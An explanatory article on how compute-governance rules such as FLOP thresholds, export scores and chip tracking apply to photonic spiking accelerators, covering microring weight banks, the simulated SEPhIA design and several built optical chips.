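# Photonic spiking accelerators under FLOP thresholds and chip tracking, and how to count optical operations

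## What compute rules measure and how light can compute

Compute governance is the regulation of AI systems through the computing power they use. Most of its rules are based on a count of arithmetic operations, either the total used to train a model or the number a chip can perform each second. Photonic spiking accelerators are experimental chips that run neural networks partly with pulses of light and analogue circuits, instead of the digital arithmetic units in ordinary AI chips. An engineer can describe what these chips do as multiplication and addition, but the light inside them is never stored as a number. Whether a rule covers these chips therefore depends on exactly what it measures, and on some fairly simple physics.

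### Operations, speed and number formats

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers in floating-point format. The format stores a number as an integer of limited length and an exponent, so 6.25 becomes 25 × 2⁻². According to *Floating-point arithmetic*, by Jeannerod, Melquiond and Muller, it is now the most common way for computers to approximate real numbers. Since 1985, the IEEE 754 standard has specified how results are rounded.

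Bit length is the number of binary digits used to store each number, commonly 32, 16, 8 or 4 in AI work. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the EU's AI Act count every operation the same at any precision, while the US export score for chips multiplies speed by bit length. Some AI hardware also computes with integers, which are not floating-point numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define "training compute" to include integer, floating-point and any other operations, because floating point dominates training today but may not always do so.

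FLOP is a quantity of work and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a speed, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. Heim and Koessler use Nvidia's A100 as an example, an AI processor with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. About 53,000 of them at full speed would reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time. Real chips are idle much of the time until data arrives, so the Commission's hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the average utilisation. At 50% utilisation, the figure in the Commission's worked examples, reaching the threshold in a week would take about 106,000 chips.

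Regulatory proposals use both units. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) mentions 10²⁰ FLOP/s as a limit on the capacity of a computing cluster and 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial ceiling on a training run. A cluster running at that limit would reach the ceiling in about 28 hours. The plural "FLOPs" and the speed unit "FLOPS" look nearly identical, and policy papers do confuse them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says compute thresholds are measured in operations per second, but lists values from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ that make sense only as totals.

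Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiply-accumulates (MACs), each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, the adjustable strength of that connection, and adds up the results, so a neuron with three inputs needs three MACs. One MAC usually counts as two operations, but AIcrowd's *flop counting model*, a software tool, counts it as one because a processor executes it as one instruction. Its total for a matrix multiplication is therefore half the textbook figure.

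Training sets a model's weights by repeatedly showing it data and correcting it. Inference is the use of the finished model. For a standard large language model, the Commission approximates training compute as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (mostly weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Processing a token takes one MAC per parameter, which counts as two operations, and working out how each weight should change takes roughly four more, which makes six. A model with a billion parameters therefore needs about six billion operations per token in training and about two billion in inference.

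### Three kinds of rule

A training threshold attaches duties to a model once the total computation that goes into training it passes a limit. The EU, California and New York have such thresholds, and an earlier US one, in Executive Order 14110, has been revoked. In principle the type of chip doesn't matter, because the total is a property of the training run. Inference mostly doesn't count toward the total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU threshold, the revoked US order and the emerging British code, and found that none of them addresses inference. A chip that only runs finished models would therefore add nothing to the total unless its output becomes training data. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate synthetic data if those data are not publicly accessible.

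Export controls on chips are based on capacity, not work done. The exporter calculates a score from the chip's peak performance before anyone has trained or run anything on it, and that score determines whether the sale needs a licence. The chip's design matters a great deal because someone has to state how many operations per second it performs and at what bit length.

Chip tracking covers any scheme that records or checks where AI chips are, who holds them or how they are used. A register of owners doesn't require counting a chip's operations, but schemes that check how a chip is used need to read information from it. Proposals for such schemes generally assume a digital processor.

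Regulators use training compute as a substitute for a model's abilities and the harm it might cause, since nobody can measure either before the model exists. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, give four reasons for using it. Performance has improved predictably with training compute (the "scaling laws"), developers can estimate compute at the planning stage, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and it rises with cost, so small developers stay below the threshold. They also concede that the link between training compute and ability has weakened, as models gain ability from longer reasoning at inference and from synthetic data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger one's outputs and gets a comparable model with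 much less computation. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accordingly treats a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, which seems the most that the evidence supports. None of these arguments depends on electronics, because training a large model on optical hardware would involve the same mathematics and, in all likelihood, produce the same abilities.

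### Multiplying and adding with light

A digital computer represents a number as a pattern of bits and calculates by switching circuits between two states. An analogue computer represents a number by the size of a physical quantity, such as a voltage or the power of a light beam, and calculates through physical processes that change or combine those quantities.

An optical device can multiply by dimming light. If a beam's power represents the input and the device lets through a set fraction of it, the output power is the input times that fraction. The usual device is a microring, a ring-shaped light channel a few micrometres in radius that acts on only one chosen wavelength. Heating the ring slightly or applying a voltage changes the fraction. Because each ring has its own wavelength, many signals can share one optical path, a technique called wavelength-division multiplexing. A row of rings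 along that path, called a weight bank, can weight all the signals at once.

Addition takes place at a photodetector, which turns light into electric current in proportion to the total power that falls on it, whatever the wavelengths. Suppose three wavelengths carry inputs of 2, 1 and 4 milliwatts, and three microrings pass 50%, 80% and 25% of them. The beams then hold 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0 milliwatts. A detector that yields one milliampere per milliwatt produces 2.8 milliamperes, which is the weighted sum:

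0.5 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.8

Optical power cannot be negative, so negative weights need extra hardware. *Broadcast and Weight* (Tait, Nahmias and colleagues, 2014), which introduced this architecture, uses two filters for each wavelength and a balanced pair of detectors whose currents subtract. With a third weight of −0.25, the net current in the example is 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8 milliamperes.

Counted as arithmetic, the three rings and their detector have performed three MACs, or six operations. An optical channel can run at 20 gigahertz and above (Shastri, Tait and colleagues, 2018, *Principles of Neuromorphic Photonics*). If the inputs change 20 billion times a second, the device does 120 billion operations a second, or 0.12 TOPS (trillions of operations per second, the usual speed figure on an AI chip's datasheet). But the device has no instructions to count and no register that holds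 a product. The figure is the number of operations in the equation the device implements, multiplied by a rate the engineer chooses to quote.

Designs differ in where they add the weighted signals. In the arrangement above, the signals travel side by side and are summed only as current in the detector, as Farmakidis, Dong and Bhaskaran stress in *Integrated Photonic Neuromorphic Computing*. Coherent designs split the light of a single laser, and the waves add by interference before they reach a detector. The side-by-side approach limits the number of inputs to a neuron, because each needs its own channel. Farmakidis and colleagues estimate that 100 wavelengths, four modes (distinct shapes in which light can travel) and two polarisations would allow at most 800 inputs.

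Precision is the other limit. A 16-bit digital multiplier always delivers 16 bits, but experimenters have to measure the precision of an analogue weight, which varies with noise, temperature and the quality of the control circuits. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (Xiang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collects microring results including about 4 bits plus a sign in 2017, 7 bits in 2020 and 9 bits in 2022. Any rule with a bit length in its formula is hard to apply to optical weights, because they aren't stored in a format with a set number of bits.

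Changing the weights is also slow. Tait and colleagues put the time at microseconds to milliseconds, compared with picoseconds for the pulses that pass through. Training changes the weights constantly, so this kind of optical weighting is better suited to inference, which uses fixed weights.

### The spiking neuron

Light handles weighted sums well, but a neural network also needs a nonlinear step after each sum. Farmakidis and colleagues describe fast, efficient nonlinearity in pure optics as still difficult, and most designs convert the light to current and perform the step electronically. In a spiking neural network, this step determines whether a neuron sends a pulse.

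The standard model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps an internal level, which works like water in a leaking bucket. Each arriving spike raises the level by the weight of its connection (or lowers it, if the weight is negative). Between arrivals the level drains away. When it reaches a threshold the neuron sends out one spike of its own, and the level returns to zero. In time steps the rule is

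V(t) = β · V(t−1) + Σ wᵢ · sᵢ(t)

where V is the level, β the share that survives the leak from one step to the next, wᵢ the weight of input i, and sᵢ either 1 (a spike) or 0 (none).

Let β be 0.8 and the threshold 1, with two inputs of weight 0.5 and 0.4. In step one, the stronger input spikes and the level rises to 0.5. In step two, nothing arrives and the level falls to 0.4. In step three, the level leaks to 0.32, then both inputs spike and raise it to 1.22, so the neuron fires and resets. If those two spikes had come several steps apart, the first would have mostly drained away before the second arrived, and the neuron would not have fired. Timing therefore carries information, unlike in an ordinary artificial neuron.

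Since sᵢ in the formula is always 0 or 1, its product with the weight is either 0 or the weight itself. A digital spiking chip can therefore skip the multiplication and add the weight only when a spike arrives. Engineers call applying one weight to one arriving spike a synaptic operation. An ordinary neuron with 1,000 inputs performs 1,000 MACs, or 2,000 operations, at every step, even if most inputs are zero. A spiking neuron with 1,000 inputs, of which 5% are active, performs 50 additions, plus a little work for the leak and the threshold. Whether to report 2,000 or 50 is a choice that changes the count by a factor of 40.

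The saving is less clear in optics. A microring dims a full-strength pulse by the same physical process as a half-strength one, so the device multiplies even when the calculation doesn't need a multiplication.

### Photonic, spiking and non-digital

A chip can be photonic, spiking or non-digital without having the other two properties, though discussions of unconventional AI hardware often conflate them. A chip is photonic if it processes signals as light. It is spiking if its neurons communicate by brief pulses and are otherwise silent. It is non-digital if physical quantities, rather than bit patterns, represent the numbers in its main calculation. Optical logic gates are photonic but digital, because they switch light between two states. IBM's TrueNorth is a spiking chip built from ordinary digital electronics. An electronic crossbar array, a grid of wires with an adjustable resistance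 at each crossing, is non-digital because it adds currents, much as a photodetector adds light, but it uses no optics or spikes.

| Hardware | Photonic | Spiking | Non-digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical logic gates | Yes | No | No |
| TrueNorth | No | Yes | No |
| Electronic crossbar array | No | No | Yes |
| Microring weight bank with steady (non-pulsed) inputs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spiking neurons in analogue electronics | No | Yes | Yes |
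| Broadcast-and-weight network of spiking lasers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SEPhIA, a spiking design that shares one multi-wavelength laser, also has all three properties. But "non-digital" describes a spiking chip imperfectly. Tait and colleagues characterise spikes as digital in amplitude, because a pulse is either present or absent, and analogue in timing. An analogue optical core also normally sits among digital circuits that set its weights and read out its results, so whether the hardware counts as non-digital can depend on whether one classifies the core or the whole package.

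## SEPhIA, a spiking design that shares one multi-wavelength laser

Researchers at Hewlett Packard Enterprise published the design of SEPhIA, a photonic spiking accelerator, in October 2025. *SEPHIA* (Hejda, Natarajan and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of microrings, the laser power and the firing rate, so readers can use these figures to test a compute rule on optical hardware. All the results come from simulation.

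The design's basic unit is an optical tile. It contains one multi-wavelength laser, a row of microrings that write spikes onto the laser's wavelengths, and a weight bank that connects those spikes to the next neurons. A network layer consists of one or more tiles side by side and the electronic neurons they drive.

### The path of one spike

Take a tile with 16 wavelengths, the size that Hejda and colleagues simulated, and a neuron that is about to fire.

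The light comes from a comb laser, whose spectrum looks like the evenly spaced teeth of a comb. The laser is a strip of semiconductor with a mirror at each end. Light bounces between the mirrors, and only wavelengths that fit the strip a whole number of times build up. The strip's length therefore sets the spacing:

spacing = c / (2 × n × L)

where c is the speed of light, n the group refractive index (how much the material slows a pulse) and L the length. Belykh, Buyalo and colleagues (2026), in *O-band DWDM data transmission with quantum dot mode-locked comb laser*, used a strip 407 micrometres long to get lines 100 gigahertz apart. Half the length would double the spacing. In most lasers of this type the lines compete for power and flicker. Mode locking, which holds the lines in a fixed phase relation, makes each one steady enough to carry a signal. At this point the light carries no data.

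All 16 wavelengths travel down one shared waveguide (a channel for light) past 16 microrings, one per neuron. At rest, each ring is tuned to its own wavelength and blocks most of it. When the neuron fires, its voltage pulse shifts the ring's resonance by about a third of a nanometre, letting the light through until the pulse ends. A spike is thus a brief brightening of one wavelength. In the researchers' ring model, transmission rises from about 3% to about 96%. The next wavelength is 0.57 nanometres away, so the shifted ring also dims that wavelength by roughly 7%. This crosstalk limits how far a ring's resonance can usefully shift.

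The waveguide then splits into 16 branches. Each branch receives all 16 wavelengths, at a sixteenth of the power.

The light on each branch passes 16 more rings, which form one row of the weight bank. SEPhIA uses two rings for each connection between neurons so that a weight can be negative, while *A silicon photonic modulator neuron* (2018), which describes the same type of network, assigns one. A spike leaves the row with a height proportional to its weight. The weighting rings keep the same setting while the network runs, unlike the rings that write spikes.

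Hejda, Doris and colleagues (2023) tested a ring of this kind with real spikes in *Interfacing spiking VCSEL-neurons with silicon photonics weight banks*. They sent light pulses shorter than a nanosecond through one ring of a four-ring bank and changed the voltage on the ring's heater in 29 steps. Near resonance, the pulse heights closely followed the expected curve. However, the spiking laser was outside the chip, the set-up included an optical amplifier, and each coupling between fibre and chip lost roughly 75 to 80% of the light.

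A photodetector at the end of each branch adds the powers of the 16 wavelengths. Interference between wavelengths flickers at the difference between their frequencies, which is at least 100 gigahertz here. The simulated detectors respond only up to 2.5 gigahertz, so the flicker averages out. The branches work in pairs, one for positive weights and one for negative, and each pair ends in balanced photodetectors. The 16 branches therefore feed eight neurons, and the 256 weighting rings hold 128 signed weights, which affects any count of the tile's operations.

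The net current flows into an analogue circuit made of ordinary CMOS transistors, the technology of nearly all digital chips. A capacitor collects the charge, and a tunable conductance lets it leak away. The capacitor's voltage is the internal level of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Near the threshold, a transistor's current grows exponentially and drives the voltage up in a sharp pulse, after which the circuit resets. Each spike also adds charge to a second capacitor, which makes the next spike harder to trigger. By adjusting these parts, the researchers made the simulated circuit fire regularly, slow down under constant input, or fire in bursts.

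The output pulse shifts a microring in the next layer's tile. That tile has its own laser light, so the spike starts again at full strength and the design needs no optical amplifier between layers.

| Stage | Medium | Form of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Comb laser | Optical | Steady power, no data |
| Ring that writes the spike | Electronic in, optical out | Pulse or no pulse, with analogue timing |
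| Split into branches | Optical | Same pulses, weaker |
| Weight bank | Optical | Analogue pulse heights |
| Balanced photodetectors | Optical in, electronic out | Analogue current, positive or negative |
| CMOS neuron | Electronic | Analogue voltage inside, all-or-nothing pulse out |

No stage in the table turns a signal into a binary number, so the network needs no internal analogue-to-digital converters, which Hejda and colleagues note can use a significant part of a photonic accelerator's energy. Digital electronics would still surround the network. The division between the analogue network and these electronics matters because the US export control on advanced chips uses the word "digital".

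### Why the neurons share a laser

Many earlier designs give every neuron its own laser. *Scalable Nanophotonic-Electronic Spiking Neural Networks* (El Srouji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a hybrid neuron in which a photodetector receives the weighted light, an analogue circuit determines whether the neuron fires, and a laser emits the spike. The laser restores the signal's strength after each layer, and different neurons can use different wavelengths.

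Lasers take up a lot of room on a chip, though. Two published laser neurons that Hejda and colleagues cite are about 1.5 millimetres long, while a microring can be less than 0.05 millimetres across. Sixteen of those laser neurons end to end would measure about 24 millimetres. With a shared comb laser, each further neuron adds a ring instead of a laser, so one comb laser of 0.4 to 1.6 millimetres plus 16 rings would measure at most 2.4 millimetres.

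Manufacturing is the other obstacle, and Belykh and colleagues describe the same problem in data links. Makers have to align each separate laser with the chip to within a micrometre, which is the main cost of the device. They could instead make an array of lasers as one piece, but then every laser in it has to work. If 90% of single lasers work, about 19% of 16-laser arrays will (0.9¹⁶). A comb laser needs only one alignment, and its length fixes the spacing of all its lines.

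*On-chip Multimode Opto-electronic Neural Network* (2026), which proposes a rival single-wavelength design, objects that multi-wavelength designs need several lasers and continuous monitoring of their microring weight banks. A comb laser mostly removes the need for several lasers, but the rings still need monitoring because a small change in temperature moves a ring off its wavelength. For the rings that write spikes, SEPhIA uses a feedback loop, which adds parts and uses power. An extra photodetector measures the light at a second output of the ring, and a control circuit corrects the voltage.

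The laser also has to be powerful enough. The SEPhIA simulations assume 16 lines at up to 4 milliwatts each, all within 2 decibels of that maximum (at least about 63% of it), and the main results use 100-gigahertz spacing. The SEPhIA paper cites *Efficient, high-power, narrow-linewidth, continuous-wave quantum-dot semiconductor comb laser* (Buyalo, Gubenko and colleagues, 2024) as support, but no laser in that work matched the assumption. A laser with 50-gigahertz spacing produced 3.5 milliwatts per line. The 100-gigahertz laser had 12 lines above 1 milliwatt, and only 9 of similar strength, at an average of 2.7 milliwatts.

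With newer lasers, 16 lines at nearly the assumed power look feasible, at least when measured at the laser chip. In April 2026 Belykh and colleagues reported a 100-gigahertz comb with either 11 lines of about 6 milliwatts each or 23 lines of about 2.3 milliwatts each, depending on a control voltage. All 16 packaged lasers they tested could produce at least 21 usable lines. In their packaged lasers, only 57% of the light reached the fibre.

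### How large a tile can be

Optical power sets one limit on the size of a tile. On its way to a detector, each wavelength in a tile with N inputs and N branches passes N writing rings and N weighting rings, and splitting leaves it with 1/N of its power. In decibels, the loss is

2 × N × (loss per ring) + 10 × log₁₀(N)

Hejda and colleagues assume a loss of 0.2 decibels per ring, so each ring passes about 95.5% of the light. With N = 16, the 32 rings together pass 23%, and splitting the light 16 ways leaves 1.4% of the original power. A laser line that starts at 4 milliwatts reaches the detector with about 57 microwatts.

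The simulated detector has a noise floor of about 1.8 microwatts, and the researchers require 4 bits of resolution, or 16 distinguishable levels. If each level has to be at least one noise floor above the last, the detector needs about 29 microwatts. A 16-input tile delivers 57 microwatts, about twice that, but a 32-input tile would deliver only 6.5. The researchers put the limit at about 16 inputs, without counting losses in the waveguides themselves. The limit also depends heavily on loss in the rings. If each ring lost 0.4 decibels, the 16-input tile would deliver only about 13 microwatts.

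The spectrum sets another limit. A microring responds to a repeating series of wavelengths, because light can fit around the ring in different whole numbers of waves. If two channels are exactly one such interval apart, the same ring dims both. All the channels of a tile therefore have to fit within one interval. For a ring of 10 micrometres radius, the interval is 1,306 gigahertz:

1,306 / 100 ≈ 13 channels at 100-gigahertz spacing

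1,306 / 15.5 ≈ 84 channels at 15.5-gigahertz spacing

At 50 gigahertz spacing, the limit would be 26. Tighter spacing allows more inputs, but it increases crosstalk, requires rings with a sharper response, and usually leaves less power in each line.

The main simulation uses 16 channels spaced 100 gigahertz apart, three more than the cited ring can separate. Hejda and colleagues call 16 a realistic size and mention ways around the spectral limit, such as filters that sort the channels into groups. A smaller ring would also help, because the interval between its resonances grows as the radius shrinks. At a radius of 8 micrometres, about the size of the rings in the 2023 weighting experiment, the interval would be roughly 1,630 gigahertz, just enough for 16 channels. The mismatch is a minor problem to fix before anyone builds the chip, and the results are nearly as good at narrower spacing,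 where 16 channels fit.

Larger layers need several tiles in parallel, and the tiles of one layer do not exchange signals. In the simulated network, 32 inputs go to 16 neurons through two tiles. Each neuron receives only half of the inputs, so the tiles provide 256 weights instead of the 512 needed for full connection. The design is also far from the scale of large AI models. At 128 signed weights per tile, holding a billion weights on a chip at once would take about 8 million tiles.

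### What the simulations found

The researchers modelled four neurons and their microrings in a circuit simulator, using device parameters from experiments, and each simulated neuron produced about a billion spikes per second. They also modelled a whole network in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, using simplified neurons, and formulas for the lasers, rings and detectors.

The network had three tiles and two layers, with 16 neurons in the first layer and 4 in the second. It sorted small greyscale pictures of clothing into T-shirts, trousers, coats and sandals, four of the ten classes in the common test set Fashion-MNIST. Each picture has 784 pixels, far too many for two 16-input tiles, so conventional software first reduced it to 32 numbers, which retained about 83% of the variation in the data. The simulation then turned each number into a random train of spikes over 35 time steps, with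 larger numbers producing more spikes. The output neuron that fired most often gave the answer. At one nanosecond per step, a rate that matches the simulated neurons, the network would classify an image in 35 nanoseconds.

The main trained network classified 91.35% of 3,900 test images correctly. Two software spiking networks of similar size, without optical effects, reached 93.65% with full connections and 92.97% with the same kind of split layer as SEPhIA. Most of the 2.3-percentage-point gap between SEPhIA and the fully connected network therefore comes from noise, crosstalk and the other physical limits in the model, with a smaller part from the missing connections. SEPhIA scored far above the roughly 25% expected from random guessing, but distinguishing four kinds of clothing is an easy test by current standards.

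Hejda and colleagues also varied the channel spacing and the quality of the rings. In each case, they report the best figure from the training runs.

| Channel spacing | Sharp rings, strong blocking | Sharp rings, weaker blocking | Broader rings, weaker blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GHz | 91.64% | 90.86% | 90.55% |
| 63 GHz | 90.36% | 91.04% | 89.64% |
| 50 GHz | 90.10% | 90.94% | 87.89% |

Accuracy changes little unless tight spacing is combined with broad rings. That combination is also more sensitive to laser power. Halving the power from its best level lowered accuracy by a further 12.8 points, compared with 0.6 points for the best design.

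A real chip would probably do worse than these figures because the simulation ignores heat spreading between devices and assumes perfectly even splitting and weights that can take any value. Training also adapted the weights to one set of laser line powers, so a chip whose laser has different line powers might need new weights.

Hardware experiments have reached a much smaller scale. In *Neuromorphic Silicon Photonic Networks* (2016), Tait, Zhou and colleagues connected two neurons through microrings on a chip and showed that the circuit behaved as neural network equations predict. The neurons were not spiking and were outside the chip, and filters kept the signals below 10 kilohertz, about 1/100,000 of SEPhIA's simulated firing rate.

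### Energy per spike

SEPhIA's main energy figure is 2.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per spike. The neuron circuit uses about 4.6 microwatts, and its wavelength carries about 2.5 milliwatts of light, the level at which the network still reaches about 90% accuracy. Dividing the total, 2.516 milliwatts, by a billion spikes per second gives 2.516 picojoules per spike. Light accounts for more than 99% of that energy.

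Hejda and colleagues also give 44 femtojoules (0.044 picojoules) for a minimal link with one writing ring and one weighting ring. This link loses so little light that the laser needs to supply only about 40 microwatts for the same power at the detector. The link carries only one weight and could not run the classifier, so 2.5 picojoules is the better figure for the simulated network.

Even that figure leaves out much of the energy a machine would use, because it counts the laser's light but not the electricity needed to produce it. The comb lasers of Buyalo and colleagues turned 15 to 30% of their electrical power into light, and the 100-gigahertz version turned 15%. Belykh and colleagues report an efficiency of just over 15% from the chip and 8% from the fibre. At 15%, the light for one spike takes about 17 picojoules of electricity, and at 8% it takes about 31.

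The calculation also assumes that the neuron fires constantly. The laser stays on even when the neuron is silent, so a neuron that spikes in 5% of the available slots uses 20 times as much energy per spike. At that rate, and with a 15% efficient laser, each spike uses about 335 picojoules. Digital spiking chips save energy when their neurons are silent, but SEPhIA saves little because nearly all its power goes to the laser.

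The total includes no power for the weight bank, on the assumption that its rings hold their settings without power. Rings that need constant heating would raise the total substantially. Tait and colleagues estimated in 2016 that a network with 576 heated rings would need an average of 5.2 milliwatts per ring, or 3 watts in total, compared with 0.1 watts for its lasers. Their figure of 180 femtojoules per synaptic operation covers only the lasers, and the heaters would raise it to about 5.4 picojoules. At the same power per ring, the 256 weighting rings of one SEPhIA tile would draw 1.3 watts, compared with 40 milliwatts of laser light. Both groups point out that rings that hold their settings by voltage or with built-in memory could avoid most of this heating power.

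Preparing inputs, running the feedback loops and counting output spikes would use additional energy. The 2.5-picojoule figure is therefore not the electricity use of a working system, though none of this shows that SEPhIA would be inefficient. The figure is also per spike, not per operation, and one spike passes through 16 weighting rings on its way to eight neurons.

### Training took place in software

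Hejda and colleagues trained the network entirely in software, using equations to represent the optical design. They used backpropagation through time, a standard method for networks whose state carries over from one step to the next. The software runs the network forward through all 35 steps and records every neuron's level and spikes, then works backward from the error in the answer to find how much each weight contributed at each step.

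Spikes make this difficult because a small change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, and only occasionally adds or removes a spike. The slope that the method needs is therefore zero almost everywhere. The researchers used the usual remedy, which is to keep the all-or-nothing spike in the forward run and substitute the slope of a smooth curve in the backward run.

The program adjusted 640 ring positions and 20 electronic gains over 15 passes through 21,760 images. All of this was conventional arithmetic on a digital computer, so a training threshold would apply to it as to any other model. At the usual six operations per weight per time step, training took about 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, not counting the simulation of the optics. That is more than fourteen orders of magnitude below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

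A finished SEPhIA chip would receive these weights and use them only for inference. Training on optical hardware is possible in principle, and El Srouji and colleagues tried it on a different kind of chip, a six-channel mesh of interferometers. The chip learned to distinguish two kinds of iris flower using four measurements, and it classified 92 of 100 samples correctly, compared with 94 for conventional regression. It performed the forward calculation optically, but a Python program on an external computer calculated the weight updates.

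## Optical chips that have been built and the performance their makers report

SEPhIA exists only in simulation, but other groups have built optical chips that run neural networks. The spiking chips come from university laboratories and have at most a few dozen neurons. Two companies have made larger, non-spiking processors, which multiply continuously varying signals by a matrix of weights. Both kinds of chip use light for only part of their work, and their published speeds depend on a convention that excludes most of the work done without light.

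### A silicon chip with microring neurons

Xiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), working in Shanghai, put spiking neurons on a chip from a commercial silicon photonics factory. *GHz spiking neuromorphic photonic chip with in-situ training* describes two networks on the chip, each with ten neurons and ten weight banks. Each bank handles ten wavelengths, so each network can hold 100 weights. The layout is broadcast-and-weight, as in SEPhIA, but each neuron is a microring instead of a transistor circuit.

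The photodetector's current injects charge into the ring, where it builds up and drains away roughly like the membrane potential of a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Above a threshold, the ring abruptly changes how much laser light gets past it, which produces an optical spike. In tests, a ring fired after three closely spaced pulses but not after a pulse that was too weak. It also responded to each of two pulses 0.25 nanoseconds apart, which is the basis for the quoted maximum rate of 4 billion spikes per second. Heaters set the weights, which kept more than 8 bits of precision at all ten wavelengths over 20 minutes of measurements.

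The chip's first task was to tell apart the letters S, J, T and U, each drawn on a grid of five by four pixels. Each column of pixels became a train of pulses on its own wavelength, and each of four output neurons had to fire for a different letter. That takes 16 weights, but the laboratory's instruments could train only four at a time. After training, each neuron fired only for its own letter. The network was trained on the same four patterns, so the test doesn't show whether it could recognise a letter drawn differently.

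In-situ training adjusts the weights using measurements of the real chip, so it can compensate for the chip's flaws. If a neuron stays silent when it should fire, the learning rule strengthens the connections whose spikes arrived early enough to have helped. If it fires when it should be silent, the rule weakens them. The rings weighted the pulses and produced the output spikes, while a Python program on a desktop computer prepared the pulses, read the output from an oscilloscope, compared it with the goal, calculated the new weights and changed the heater voltages.

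The paper's best-known result is 80% accuracy on video from KTH, a standard collection of clips of human movement. Xiang, Fang and colleagues took 40 clips of boxing, waving and clapping, trained on 30 and tested on 10, so the network classified eight clips correctly. Each frame has 4,096 pixels, so the three output neurons need 12,288 weights, far more than the chip holds. Digital electronics did all the weighting, about 480,000 MACs over the 39 time steps of a clip, and a single microring acted as each of the three neurons in turn. The quoted speed of 16 million clips per second covers only the 63 nanoseconds in which the ring receives sums that the electronics have already computed.

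### Laser neurons and reinforcement learning

A group at Xidian University in Xi'an, led by a different Xiang, built a larger optical layer from two chips, one for the weights and one for the neurons. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) described it in *Nonlinear Photonic Neuromorphic Chips for Spiking Reinforcement Learning*, published in the journal Optica. The science press covered the paper in March 2026.

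The weighting chip is a mesh of Mach–Zehnder interferometers. Each one splits light between two paths, slightly delays the light in one path with a heater, and recombines the two. The delay determines how much light leaves by each exit. The mesh spreads 16 inputs over 16 outputs in adjustable proportions, which amounts to multiplying by a 16 × 16 matrix.

The second chip holds 16 lasers. Each laser contains a saturable absorber, a material that blocks weak light but turns transparent under strong light. When the mesh sends in enough light, the absorber clears and the laser emits a pulse whose height doesn't depend on the input. Each laser can emit up to about 5 billion pulses a second.

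Xiang, Chen and colleagues count 272 trainable parameters: 256 weights and 16 firing thresholds. But the mesh has only 152 heaters, so the 256 weights can't all vary independently and the chip can only approximate most matrices. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the tuned chip reached 0.83 for one task and 0.82 for the other.

Both tasks are standard exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In CartPole it balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Pendulum it swings a pendulum upright and holds it there. The actor network, which chose the actions, was a spiking network with three layers of weights, and only the middle layer ran on the chips. The critic network, needed only in training, was an ordinary software network that estimated how promising each situation was.

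Training had three stages:

1. The actor and critic learned the task entirely in software.
2. A computer tuned the mesh to imitate the middle layer's weights. It nudged all 152 heater voltages at random, measured whether the chip's matrix had moved closer to the target, and adjusted the voltages accordingly. This took more than 2,000 rounds.
3. The computer copied the weights measured on the chip back into the software model, kept them fixed, and retrained the rest of the network around them.

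The researchers then fed 200 recorded situations from each task through the chips and passed the lasers' output to the final layer in software. The decisions matched those of the software model 98.5% of the time in CartPole and 98% in Pendulum. These figures measure agreement with the software model, not success at the tasks. Nanowerk's *Photonic chips enable real time learning in spiking neural networks* (2026) reports that the system achieved perfect scores on CartPole, but the reward curves behind that statement come from the software retraining, and all the trial and error took place on a computer.

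| Step | Microring chip, four letters | Laser chips, control tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the input pulses | Computer | Computer, including the network's first layer |
| Apply the weights | Light | Light |
| Fire or stay silent | Microring driven by current | Laser |
| Judge the result | Computer | Computer |
| Calculate weight changes | Computer | Computer |
| Hold the weights | Heaters on the chip | Heaters on the chip |

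The widely reported figure of 320 picoseconds is the time a signal takes to pass through the optical layer, including weighting and firing. It excludes the time taken by the equipment that prepares the input and reads the output. Optica's *Photonic chips advance real time learning in spiking neural systems* says the group next wants to build a 128-channel version. A mesh of the same design with 128 channels would need 8,384 heaters to approximate 16,384 weights. The present set-up uses 16 separate lasers for its input light, and Optica adds that practical use would first require a compact chip that combines the parts.

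### Matrix processors from two companies

In April 2025, *Nature* published papers on two optical processors, one from Lightelligence of Shanghai and one from Lightmatter of Boston. Both processors multiply a list of inputs by a matrix, as the weight bank does in a spiking network, but their inputs can take many values instead of two.

Lightelligence's PACE processor multiplies by a 64 × 64 matrix. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a review by the company's staff, reports that PACE has more than 16,000 optical components, an average precision of 7.61 bits and a delay of 3 nanoseconds per multiplication. *Metadevices that compute* (2026), a survey of optical computing hardware, lists its speed as 8.19 TOPS. Lightelligence's *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (2026) quotes the founder as saying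 that the company released PACE in 2021 and published the details later to attract others to the field.

PACE was demonstrated mainly on an optimisation task, the Ising problem, rather than a neural network. In an Ising problem, many two-way switches influence one another, and the goal is to find the combination of settings with the lowest total energy. PACE multiplies the current settings by the matrix of influences, adds noise to keep the search from getting stuck, and feeds the result back in. Liu and colleagues report that it reaches good solutions about a hundred times faster than commercial graphics processors (GPUs). Each step uses the result of the previous one, so a short delay matters more here than high throughput.

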